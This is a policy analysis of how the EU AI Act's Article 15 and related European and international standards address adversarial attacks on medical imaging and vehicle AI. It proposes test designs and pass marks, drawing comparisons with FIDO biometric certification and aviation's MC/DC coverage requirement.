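The EU's AI Act sets requirements for "high-risk" AI systems, which include most diagnostic software. Article 15 covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and, unlike the EU's device regulations, explicitly mentions adversarial examples. From August 2028, the Act should give hospitals a firmer basis for asking how a diagnostic program performs under attack.

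### The wording of Article 15

The European Commission's *Article 15* gives the full text. A high-risk system must reach an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and keep it throughout its life. Paragraph 4 is about errors and faults that nobody intends, and asks makers to build systems "as resilient as possible" against them. Paragraph 5 is about attackers and lists:

- data poisoning
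- model poisoning, in which someone tampers with a pre-trained component that the maker builds on
- adversarial examples
- confidentiality attacks, such as extracting patients' data from a model
- flaws in the model

The maker's technical solutions must include, "where appropriate", measures to "prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for" these attacks.

Article 15 doesn't name adversarial training or any other defence against adversarial examples. Recital 76, a passage in the Act's preamble that the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, mentions only "security controls" as an example of a suitable measure. The maker of a chest X-ray program could respond to the five verbs like this:

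| Verb | Possible measure |
|---|---|
| Prevent | Train the model against small pixel changes, or accept only images that the scanner has signed |
| Detect | Compare each image's hash with the one stored at capture |
| Respond | Withhold the program's result and alert the radiologist |
| Resolve | Retrain the model against the new attack |
| Control | Have a radiologist read every scan, whatever the program reports |

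A maker could do something under every heading without adversarial training.

A maker could use "where appropriate" to justify leaving out one measure because another is enough, or ignoring a whole type of attack because the risk is low. The second argument might work for a program that runs inside a hospital where every scanner digitally signs its images, but it would be much weaker for a phone app that accepts photographs of moles from anyone.

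Paragraph 5 also refers to "unauthorised third parties", but it seems more natural to read the duty as covering the dishonest clinic that alters its own photographs. A maker might argue that the clinic falls outside the duty because it has permission to submit pictures. But the clinic has no permission to manipulate the result, and the sentence on adversarial examples does not repeat the limit to unauthorised third parties.

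### Two meanings of robustness, and one of "appropriate"

Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025) point out in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* that the Act puts resistance to adversarial examples, which machine-learning researchers call robustness, under cybersecurity in paragraph 5. What the Act calls "robustness", in paragraph 4, is closer to natural robustness. A maker who tests a program on blurred scans and on images from another manufacturer's scanner therefore has evidence for paragraph 4 but almost none for paragraph 5.

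They also criticise the law for vagueness, and "appropriate" is the obvious example. Article 8 of the Act clarifies the requirements somewhat by tying them to the product's intended purpose and the generally acknowledged state of the art. By that standard, a maker can hardly claim that PGD is unknown. But the Act also requires "appropriate" accuracy, and adversarial training usually lowers accuracy. If the training makes a program miss more cancers in ordinary scans and fewer in altered ones, the Act provides no rule for deciding whether the program complies better or worse.

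Article 15 of the Act requires makers to declare a product's accuracy, and the metric they used, in its instructions for use. Article 13 requires the instructions to also state the levels of robustness and cybersecurity that the makers tested for. This could give hospitals the robustness figure that American public summaries leave out. But the Act does not prescribe a metric for robustness, so one maker might report accuracy under AutoAttack while another only names the standard it followed.

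### Which products, and from when

Article 15 does not yet apply to anyone, because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the high-risk requirements. The regulation has been in force since 27 July 2026 and cites late standards and slow preparation by national authorities as reasons for the delay.

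| Product | How the requirements reach it | From |
|---|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III, such as software that screens job applicants | Directly | 2 December 2027 |
| Medical devices that need approval from a notified body | Directly | 2 August 2028 |
| Machinery | Through machinery law, which must reflect them | 2 August 2028 |
| Road vehicles | Through vehicle law, which must take them into account | No date |

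AI that sorts emergency patients by urgency is also on the Annex III list, so it may have to comply eight months before other medical software.

Annex I of the Act divides product laws into Section A, whose products must meet the Act's requirements directly, and Section B, whose products, including vehicles, are mostly subject to their own legislation. In December 2025 the European Commission published a proposal on medical devices that would move them from Section A to Section B, according to LexisNexis' *European Commission seeks to ease AI Act burden* (2025). The Omnibus moved only machinery, leaving devices in Section A. The law firm Taylor Wessing considers the question of whether the high-risk rules cover AI devices "now settled", but the separate proposal could reopen it.

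The Omnibus also contains three provisions that could soften Article 15.

By 2 August 2027, the Commission must specify where it will limit the Act's requirements because a Section A law already gives equal or better protection. The case for exempting device makers from paragraph 5 looks weak, because the device regulations do not mention adversarial examples.

Another provision treats a system as meeting Article 15's cybersecurity requirements if it satisfies the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of connected products. The provision will not help either industry, because the Cyber Resilience Act excludes medical devices and motor vehicles.

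The third, which matters more, lets a maker that has sold even one unit of a type and model before 2 August 2028 keep selling that model without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. An older X-ray program could therefore stay on sale for years with no defence against altered scans. Its maker might even hesitate to add adversarial training, since retraining could count as a significant change and bring in all the requirements at once. Systems intended for public authorities, which may include some public hospitals, must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

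### Cars and Section B

Vehicle laws are in Section B, so a carmaker has no direct duty under Article 15. The AI Act amends the EU's vehicle approval laws instead. Since 27 July 2026, the Commission has had to take the high-risk requirements into account when it writes further rules under those laws for AI safety components. Under the Omnibus, Section B laws are expected to incorporate matching requirements "in due course".

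The duty is weaker than the one for machinery, where the Commission must ensure by a fixed date that its rules reflect the AI Act's requirements. The Commission could take Article 15 into account and conclude that a safety case already covers attacks. An extra European test for stickers on road signs could also be hard to fit with the mutual recognition of approvals under UN Regulation 185, which gives the Commission a practical reason not to add one.

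Carmakers may still encounter Article 15 earlier, during trials. Under a new Article 60a, EU countries can allow tests of Section B products in real-world conditions, partly to check the products against Articles 8 to 15. A country could ask a company that wants to test on its roads how the car responds to adversarial signs, but the country isn't required to ask.

### The European standards for Article 15

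Harmonised standards are supposed to define "appropriate" in terms an engineer can check. Nolte and colleagues note that these standards were originally due on 30 April 2025. The standard most relevant to adversarial examples was still a draft in 2026.

That draft is prEN 18282, published in May as CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026). The German edition, DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), was open for public comment until 15 July. The committee still has to deal with the comments and put a final text to the vote, and the Commission then has to accept it. Until then, following the draft gives no presumption of conformity.

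Under the draft, a maker describes the product's circumstances, identifies vulnerabilities and threats, decides which risks are relevant, then selects measures, tests them and finally documents the result. The section on measures groups those for adversarial attacks under the same five verbs as Article 15. The section on adversarial testing covers which attacks are relevant, how to design and run the tests, and what to assume about the attacker's knowledge. This is much closer to a threat model than the fuzzing and penetration testing in the FDA's draft.

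Its introduction lets a maker replace any technique that is "not reasonably attainable" with an alternative, provided the maker justifies this in the technical documentation. For example, a small company with 2,000 mammograms could argue that adversarial training would damage its model too much, and propose signed images and a second reader instead.

The draft promises "objective criteria" for deciding whether a measure is adequate. But its clause on acceptance criteria takes up only part of a page. That leaves little room for pass marks for systems that read scans, screen job applications or do anything else the Act regulates, so the maker will probably have to set its own.

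The draft also defines an adversarial example narrowly, as an input with "a small perturbation", such as artificial noise, that causes markedly different and unwanted behaviour. Some physical attacks may not fit this definition. A sticker makes a large change to a few pixels, and the fake-sign posters that Ma and colleagues tested do not alter an existing sign at all. The draft's wider definition of model evasion would cover both, so a maker who tests only faint noise would be relying on the narrower definition.

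The same committee has planned a separate standard on accuracy and robustness, prEN 18229-2. Based on how the Act divides the subject, it should deal mainly with errors and ordinary changes. Most of the relevant advice on adversarial examples would therefore be in the cybersecurity standard, although an engineer would naturally look in the robustness standard first.

iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence* (2026) shows that the formal vote on the related quality management standard closed on 11 June 2026, while DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026) was open for comment until 11 November. The cybersecurity draft depends on the risk management standard because its findings go into the maker's general risk process rather than a separate one.

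If the standards are late again, device makers will have to prove compliance directly to notified bodies. The Omnibus provides for these bodies to be designated for particular kinds of AI, including systems that process images and video, which is meant to ensure that they are competent. Even a competent body, however, would have no agreed figure to compare a test result with.

### ETSI's finished standard

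Europe already has one finished standard on AI security, ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (EN 304 223). ETSI adopted it in December 2025, and national bodies had until 30 September 2026 to do the same. ETSI describes it as "positioned to support" the cybersecurity provisions of the EU AI Act. However, a European Standard is not automatically a harmonised one, and EN 304 223 gives no presumption of conformity with Article 15 of the Act.

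Its central requirement is that developers and operators "shall ensure" that AI systems can "withstand adversarial AI attacks, unexpected inputs and AI system failure". In practice, this cannot mean complete resistance. No image classifier on the public leaderboards would pass, since even the best ImageNet network still fails on more than a quarter of attacked pictures. The standard also accepts that AI systems will keep a higher level of risk after developers have applied controls, and it lets operators consider cost when choosing them. It leaves companies to decide how much resistance is enough.

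ETSI also counts data poisoning as a type of adversarial attack, so a company could protect only its training data and believe it had dealt with adversarial attacks, even if its model still failed on every altered picture.

The testing rules are more useful. Developers must security-test every model before release, and should treat a major update as a new model and test it again. The standard only recommends independent testers. If developers find a threat they cannot resolve, they must tell the system's operator, who must tell the users. A developer whose X-ray program fails under PGD could therefore comply by warning the hospital clearly.

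The standard does not mention adversarial training. For help with analysing threats, it refers readers to the 2023 edition of NIST's report on adversarial machine learning, but they can conform to the standard without following the report.

### ISO, IEC and NIST documents

The international documents mostly explain how to think about attacks or how to measure resistance to them. ISO/IEC TR 24029-1 surveys ways to assess the robustness of neural networks. ISO/IEC 24029-2 describes how to use one of these, formal methods, which try to prove that a network's answer is stable within a stated range of input changes. Le and Cao often could not obtain such proofs even for small networks. The proofs also depend on the software that produces them, and Talluri cites a benchmark that exposed bugs in three established verification programs.

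ISO/IEC TR 5469 covers AI in functional safety, the engineering of systems that must not fail dangerously. It lists resilience to adversarial and intentionally malicious inputs among the properties engineers should consider. ISO/PAS 8800 gives carmakers more specific advice. ISO/IEC 27090 gives guidance on threats to the security of AI systems, and prEN 18282 still cited it as a draft in May 2026.

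| Document | Status | Adversarial training | Numerical pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 15, EU AI Act | Law, applies to devices from August 2028 | Not named; measures against adversarial examples "where appropriate" | None |
| prEN 18282 | Draft, in public enquiry in 2026 | Not unavoidable; makers may justify alternatives | Short clause on acceptance criteria |
| ETSI EN 304 223 | European Standard, December 2025 | Not named | None |
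| ISO/IEC TR 24029-1 and ISO/IEC 24029-2 | Technical report (2021) and standard (2023) | Not required; they deal with assessment | None |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | Technical report, 2024 | Not required; the report is descriptive | None |
| ISO/IEC 27090 | Draft in May 2026 | Not required; the document is guidance | None |
| NIST AI 100-2 | Voluntary report, 2025 | Described as one of three resilient types of defence | None |

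NIST's report is the most favourable to adversarial training but has the least legal force, since it describes the method without binding anyone to use it. The legal duty in the EU AI Act does not mention adversarial training, so citing the two together does not show that the law specifically requires it.

Testing tools can make these documents seem more precise than they are. Talluri's AUTO-ART runs more than 50 attacks and links its results to the EU AI Act and other frameworks, which can help a maker organise its evidence. But it can't establish that a robust accuracy of 60 per cent is appropriate for a mammography program, because nobody has decided what level such a program needs.

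### Too vague, or general on purpose

Suppose two companies sold the same undefended CT network, the one Joel and colleagues tested. One could report its accuracy under a weak PGD attack (about 42 per cent) and the other its accuracy under a stronger one (about 26 per cent). Both would have carried out an adversarial test, but a hospital comparing the two figures would probably buy from the company that used the weaker attack.

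Defenders of general wording reply that Article 15 has to cover software that reads scans, screens job applicants and marks exams. A limit on pixel changes would not apply to a job application, and no single limit would suit all images. The ImageNet leaderboard uses 4/255, or about 0.016, which is ten times the strongest attack in the main kidney cancer comparison by Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues. A law that adopted the leaderboard's figure might make an ordinary tissue classifier impossible to sell, and would still not cover the sticker on the stop sign. Changing a statute also takes years, which is too slow to keep up with attacks that can appear in a week.

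This is a good defence of the Act but a weaker one of its supporting documents. Article 15 leaves the detail to standards, but the draft standard also covers every high-risk product and leaves much of the decision to the maker, who has the most to gain from an easy test. Somebody eventually has to set a number for a particular kind of product.

Article 15 of the AI Act requires the Commission to encourage benchmarks and ways of measuring robustness, working with metrology institutes, which maintain units of measurement. The Omnibus also requires it to request standards that help makers comply with both the AI Act and the law covering their product. Such a standard for diagnostic imaging could specify an attack to test against, a maximum perturbation size and a minimum sensitivity, because it would not also have to cover unrelated uses such as exam marking.

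## What a standard would have to contain

The FIDO Alliance, an industry group that sets standards for logging in without passwords, already certifies products against deliberate deception. Its *FIDO Biometrics Requirements* (2025) requires an accredited laboratory to attack a finished fingerprint, face or voice reader with 14 kinds of fake, at two levels of difficulty. To pass, the reader must accept each kind of fake no more than 15 per cent of the time and reject fewer than 7 per cent of genuine attempts. For a higher grade, those limits are 7 and 5 per cent. The limit on rejecting genuine attempts prevents a maker from passing with a reader that rejects nearly everyone. The pass marks are all error rates, and none depends on how the maker trained the software.

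A fake finger is a physical object shown to a sensor, much like a sticker on a sign, so the comparison with cars is fairly close.

### Seven tests for "best practice"

Calling adversarial training best practice for a product would be justified if a standard and the evidence behind it passed seven tests.

1. The threat model names a hazard. It sets out who might alter the input, what they can change and who could get hurt. Otherwise a maker can defend against changes that no real attacker would choose.
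2. Independent attackers test the finished product, adapt their attacks to it, and work in a way that a second laboratory can repeat. A maker has little reason to look hard for the attack that defeats its own model.
3. The pass mark follows from the harm. A robust accuracy of 60 per cent may be ample for one product and dangerous in another.
4. Ordinary performance has a floor, and the floor applies to every subgroup. Attacks are rare and ordinary inputs are not, so a small loss on ordinary inputs can outweigh a large gain under attack.
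5. The method beats the alternatives in the whole system. A better detector adds little if a map or a signature check already stops the attack.
6. The maker retests after each retraining, because the same recipe can produce a robust network on one run and a fragile one on the next.
7. A consensus body adopts the standard. Otherwise each company can define best practice as whatever it already does.

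A standard that requires only a result does not need the fifth test. If a car stops at stop signs with adversarial patches and still drives well, the regulator does not need to know whether adversarial training was better than the alternatives.

A rule that requires adversarial training needs all seven, and the fifth is the hardest. Researchers would have to build the same product with adversarial training and with each serious alternative, keep ordinary performance equal, and test every version against the same adaptive attackers. Adversarial training would have to outperform the alternatives for most makers' products, since the rule would bind all makers. A standards body with weaker evidence could still list it as one acceptable way to reach the result.

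The second test's requirements are in tension because an attacker's improvisation is hard to repeat. One remedy is to test in two stages. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) warns that robustness evaluations often have methodological flaws and presents AttackBench, a protocol for ranking attack programs. A good program consistently finds the smallest change that fools a model within a limited number of queries. A standard could name a highly ranked program for the first stage, then give skilled testers a fixed number of days to do better. If the testers keep their altered inputs, another laboratory can rerun a successful attack without repeating the search that found it.

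The pass mark should apply to each kind of attack separately, as FIDO's does, because a model can do well on average and still be weak against one kind. When Talluri tested leading CIFAR-10 models against several kinds of attack, the models' average robustness was 23.5 points higher than their worst-case robustness.

### What 300 failed attacks prove

The arithmetic for random checks that find no attack also applies to attacks that all fail. If a laboratory makes n independent attacks and none succeeds, the true success rate is, with 95 per cent confidence, no higher than

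$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

For 300 attacks this is 0.99 per cent, and a bound a tenth as large takes about ten times as many attacks.

The bound covers only the kind of attack the laboratory tried. Three hundred failed attacks with stickers are no evidence about attacks with a projector. A standard that covers five kinds of attack therefore needs 300 trials of each. It needs no statistical correction for running five tests, because a product has to pass all of them. If any kind of attack succeeds against the product more than 1 per cent of the time, the product has at most a 5 per cent chance of passing.

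Test runs can easily fail to be independent. Three hundred video frames of one patched sign are closer to one trial than to 300. If the laboratory instead drives past each of 30 patches ten times, and results for the same patch have a correlation of 0.5, the 300 runs are roughly equivalent to 300 / (1 + 9 × 0.5), or about 55, independent ones. The bound then rises from 1 per cent to about 5 per cent.

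A rule that allows no successful attacks also fails many good products. A car fooled by 0.3 per cent of patches is well within a 1 per cent limit, but it would have only a 41 per cent chance of getting through 300 trials without being fooled. If the test ran 1,000 trials and allowed up to four successful attacks, the car would pass about 82 per cent of the time, and the bound would still be just below 1 per cent. The FIDO Alliance expects makers to aim well inside its limits on ordinary errors because results vary from one test to the next.

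Repeated attempts weaken the test too. A product with a true success rate of exactly 1 per cent has a 5 per cent chance of passing in one try, but a 40 per cent chance of passing at least once in ten. Laboratories would therefore have to report failed attempts, and a maker should have to change something before trying again.

### A stop-sign detector

To derive a pass mark from harm, a regulator needs a tolerable rate of harm and an estimate of how often attacks happen. Suppose it accepts one missed stop caused by a patch per 100 million stop signs passed, and estimates that one sign in a million carries a patch. Patches may then succeed at most 1 per cent of the time, which 300 trials can check. Both input rates are invented, and the share of signs with patches could change quickly. If attackers patched ten times as many signs, the limit would fall to 0.1 per cent.

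The limit has to apply to the whole car, because even the detector that Wu and colleagues trained on stop-sign patches was far from meeting it on its own.

A German project also applied the requirement to the entire system. In *Towards Audit Requirements for AI-Based Systems in Mobility Applications*, Alagarswamy, Berghoff and colleagues (2023) drafted 50 audit requirements and tried three of them on a system that recognises traffic signs. The team came from the car supplier ZF, the testing company TÜViT and Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI). BSI had noted in *AIMobilityAuditPrep* (2022) that suitable standards for the risks of AI in vehicles were missing. Under Requirement 7, the entire system must stay within an "allowed worst-case error", whether the cause is bad weather or an attack. The team rates this requirement "highly recommended" at all four of the car industry's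 risk levels, but each application still needs its own error limit.

The table shows what a requirement with numbers might look like. The 95 per cent and the 80 metres come from the British worked example for stop signs, and the other limits are invented for illustration.

| Part | Illustration: stop-sign detector in a driverless car |
|---|---|
| Hazard | The car drives through a stop sign because somebody has put a printed patch on it. |
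| Attacker | Can cover up to 20 per cent of the sign with one patch and has a copy of the car's software, but cannot alter the car. |
| Attack test | An accredited laboratory designs 300 patches against the release version, each from a separate random start, and drives towards each one once at 15 to 35 miles per hour. |
| Pass mark | The car stops at all 300 signs. |
| Ordinary performance | The detector finds unaltered signs in 95 per cent of frames within 80 metres, separately for each listed condition of weather and light. The car makes no more needless stops than it did before the maker added the defence. |
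| Retraining | The laboratory repeats both tests whenever the network's weights change. |
| Method | The maker chooses. |

For driving, test results should be broken down by weather and light instead of by patient subgroup, since a detector that does well on average may still fail in fog. The standard also needs a limit on needless stops, because without one a car that stopped at every junction would pass the attack test. Fake signs need a separate test, which the car fails if it brakes for a poster.

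Changing the last row to "the maker trains against patches" would require the fifth test. Wu and colleagues compared adversarial training with their own defence, which is the right kind of evidence, but a fair comparison would need adaptive attacks on both defences and a car that the software controls, with sign memory switched on.

### A mammography aid

For a program that helps a radiologist read mammograms, ordinary performance probably matters more for preventing harm than resistance to attack. If attackers alter the scans of 1 in 10,000 women with cancer, a defence that lowers sensitivity by two percentage points causes about 200 missed cancers for every one it could prevent.

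Showing that sensitivity has not fallen by two points takes a large study. If one group of women with cancer gets the ordinary version and another gets the robust version, each group needs about

$$n = \frac{(z_{0.95}+z_{0.80})^2 \; 2p(1-p)}{d^2} = \frac{(1.645+0.842)^2 \times 2 \times 0.9 \times 0.1}{0.02^2} \approx 2{,}780$$

Here p is the sensitivity of both versions and d is the largest loss of sensitivity the standard allows. The value 1.645 limits the chance of wrongly approving a version that is two percentage points less sensitive to 5 per cent. The value 0.842 gives an equally sensitive version an 80 per cent chance of passing. If 1 per cent of women at screening have cancer, each group would need about 278,000 women.

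A maker needs far fewer cancers if it runs both versions on the same stored scans, because only cancers that one version finds and the other misses then add to the uncertainty. If the versions disagree on 6 per cent of cancers, 0.06 replaces 2p(1−p) in the formula and about 930 cancers are enough.

A two-point margin is still generous, given the 200 missed cancers. But a half-point margin would need 16 times as many cases, about 44,500 per group in the unpaired design. A study of practical size may therefore be unable to rule out a loss that outweighs the benefit of the defence.

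Testing each subgroup separately makes this harder. Suppose the standard names six groups and allows a loss of up to five points in each. With the same 6 per cent disagreement, a sound program tested on about 150 cancers per group would have an 80 per cent chance of passing in any one group, but about a 26 per cent chance (0.8⁶) of passing in all six. With about 300 cancers per group, its chance of passing in all six would rise to roughly 83 per cent. FIDO's comparison between demographic groups is optional, but it should be compulsory for a cancer program, because adversarial training can do more damage where examples are scarce, as Han and colleagues found for pneumonia.

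This second sample is also an illustration with invented limits.

| Part | Illustration: mammography aid |
|---|---|
| Hazard | The program misses a cancer because somebody has altered the scan. |
| Attacker | Can change each pixel by up to 1 per cent of the brightness range after the scanner saves the image, and has a copy of the program, but cannot forge the scanner's digital signature. |
| Attack test | Independent testers attack scans from 300 women whose cancers the program finds when the scans are unaltered. |
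| Pass mark | At most eight attacks hide the cancer without triggering a warning that the scan has changed. |
| Ordinary performance | Sensitivity and specificity have each fallen by less than 2 points overall, and by less than 5 points in each of six groups defined by age, breast density and make of scanner. |
| Retraining | The testers repeat the attacks and the comparison after each retraining. |
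| Method | The maker chooses. |

If eight of 300 attacks succeed, the upper bound on the success rate is just below 5 per cent. The fuzz and penetration tests that the FDA's draft sets as a minimum would not produce this figure. A maker might offer a certificate of robustness to changes of this size instead of running the attacks, but Cullen and colleagues complain that practitioners lack clear criteria for judging certification schemes.

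A program that checks signatures could pass the attack test without adversarial training and without losing any sensitivity. Adversarial training would therefore probably fail the fifth test in hospitals whose scanners sign their images. It would be more likely to pass where the program has to accept images from older equipment that cannot sign them.

### How aviation came to require coverage testing

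Structural coverage is a testing practice that became a recognised requirement for aircraft software. It measures how much of a program's code the tests have exercised. The strictest form in the aviation standard is modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), which requires tests to show that every condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself.

A warning that sounds if A or B is true needs only three tests for modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC): A true and B false, A false and B true, and both false. *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* (Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues, 2001) explains that a decision with n inputs generally needs at least n + 1 tests for MC/DC, compared with 2ⁿ to try every combination. A decision with 36 inputs, a size found in real aircraft code, would generally need at least 37 tests for MC/DC. Trying all of its roughly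 69 billion combinations would take nearly 22 years at 100 tests a second.

The MC/DC requirement came ten years after the first version of the software standard. That version, DO-178 (1982), described "best practices" in conceptual terms, according to Rockwell Collins' *Formal Methods and DO 178C* (2012). A 1985 revision set out development processes and three levels of software. In 1992, DO-178B replaced these with five levels and a list of objectives. It requires MC/DC only at Level A, for software whose failure could be catastrophic.

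Aircraft software certification depended heavily on institutions. *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software* (Rushby, 2011) describes committees that include all interested parties and must by law meet in public. The US aviation regulator, the FAA, then accepted DO-178B as "a means, but not the only means" of getting approval. Because checking compliance takes a vast amount of work, the FAA also authorizes companies' own engineers to do much of it.

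Eight years after DO-178B, critics in the industry were still calling MC/DC expensive and ineffective, and neither side had much public data. In *An Empirical Evaluation of the MCDC Coverage Criterion on the HETE-2 Satellite*, Dupuy and Leveson (2000) tried MC/DC on about 6,000 lines of code that controlled a satellite's orientation. They first tested the software against its specification, then added tests until they reached MC/DC. Coverage testing took about 40 per cent of the total testing time and found important errors that the first round could not have detected. Dupuy and Leveson acknowledged that one case could not settle the dispute.

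A year later, *An Investigation of Three Forms of the Modified Condition Decision Coverage (MCDC)* (Chilenski, 2001) reported that MC/DC had a high chance of detecting errors for the number of tests it took. Despite its precise definition, the requirement had been open to interpretation for nine years. The FAA-sponsored study found that companies had used several interpretations to certify aircraft, and recommended settling on one.

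Rushby notes that by 2011 nobody had ascribed a crash in passenger service to a software error. That record does not show how much MC/DC contributed to safety, because DO-178B has 66 objectives for Level A software, and Rushby also credits thorough accident investigation, slow change and a culture of safety. In the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, in 2018 and 2019, flight control software acted on a false sensor reading, as its design allowed, and coverage testing cannot fix a bad design.

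Aviation required coverage testing on the basis of a good argument and strong institutions, with little public data. A standards body could do the same for adversarial training, but it should ask for more evidence first, because adversarial training changes the network itself and can make its answers to ordinary inputs worse. Coverage testing takes time and money, but the program's behaviour changes only if engineers find an error and fix it.

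Another reason aviation regulates effort is that its acceptable failure rates are too low to verify by testing, which is less of a problem for attacks. Its guidance puts the acceptable rate of catastrophic failure at about one in a billion flight hours, and demonstrating that by testing would take some 3 billion hours without a failure. Rushby, in *Scientific Certification*, summarises the industry's answer as "we'll show how hard we've tried". Checking an attack success rate of 1 per cent takes only 300 trials, so a regulator worried about patches can usually measure the result.

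If a standards body decided to require adversarial training, it should state the purpose of the requirement. DO-178B lets a company propose an alternative to MC/DC that serves the same intent, but does not state the intent. Rushby identifies at least three purposes: thorough testing, detailed requirements and the discovery of code that can never run. A substitute that achieved only the first could leave the aircraft less safe. A rule on adversarial training would need to state which attacks the trained model should resist, so that an assessor could judge a substitute. It might also need an exception process like the one in NASA's *SWE-219*, which requires 100 per cent MC/DC for safety-critical software but lets reviewers waive the shortfall if the project gives a reason.

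### Training to the test

Makers can train for a fixed test. If the standard published 300 patches, a carmaker could add all 300 to its training data and pass with a car that new patches would still fool.

Aviation engineers met the same problem, because a programmer can reach full coverage by reading the code and writing tests to match. Hayhurst and colleagues insist that coverage is a measure, not a way of testing. The tests have to come from the requirements. If they leave some code uncovered, engineers should ask which requirement is missing rather than write a test from the code, which tends to confirm whatever the code already does. Chilenski likewise advises improving the requirements-based tests.

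For attacks, this means publishing the limits on the attacker and the pass mark but creating the patches only after the maker has submitted its final version. The maker can still train against patches in general, which the standard should encourage, but not on the 300 patches used in the test. FIDO has a similar safeguard for software that runs on ordinary phones and computers. The laboratory has sole access to the product during the test and may not share the test images with the product's maker.

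This reply works less well against new kinds of attack. A maker that trains hard against patches may neglect shadows and projected light if the standard leaves them out. The laboratory could add one unannounced kind of attack, but makers would reasonably object to failing a requirement they had never seen. A fair compromise would be to choose that attack from a published list too long for a maker to prepare for each item separately.

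A standard would need frequent revision, because new attacks can enter the test only when the standard changes. FIDO's draft of January 2018 let some kinds of fake succeed up to half the time. By 2021 the limits were 15 and 7 per cent, and in 2023 the alliance added deepfake videos. Frequent revision also risks introducing errors. In the 2025 edition, the limits given in the table and the text for how often some grades of reader may accept the wrong person differ by a factor of 100. But the 20 years between the 1992 and 2012 editions of the aircraft standard would be far too long for a standard on attacks.
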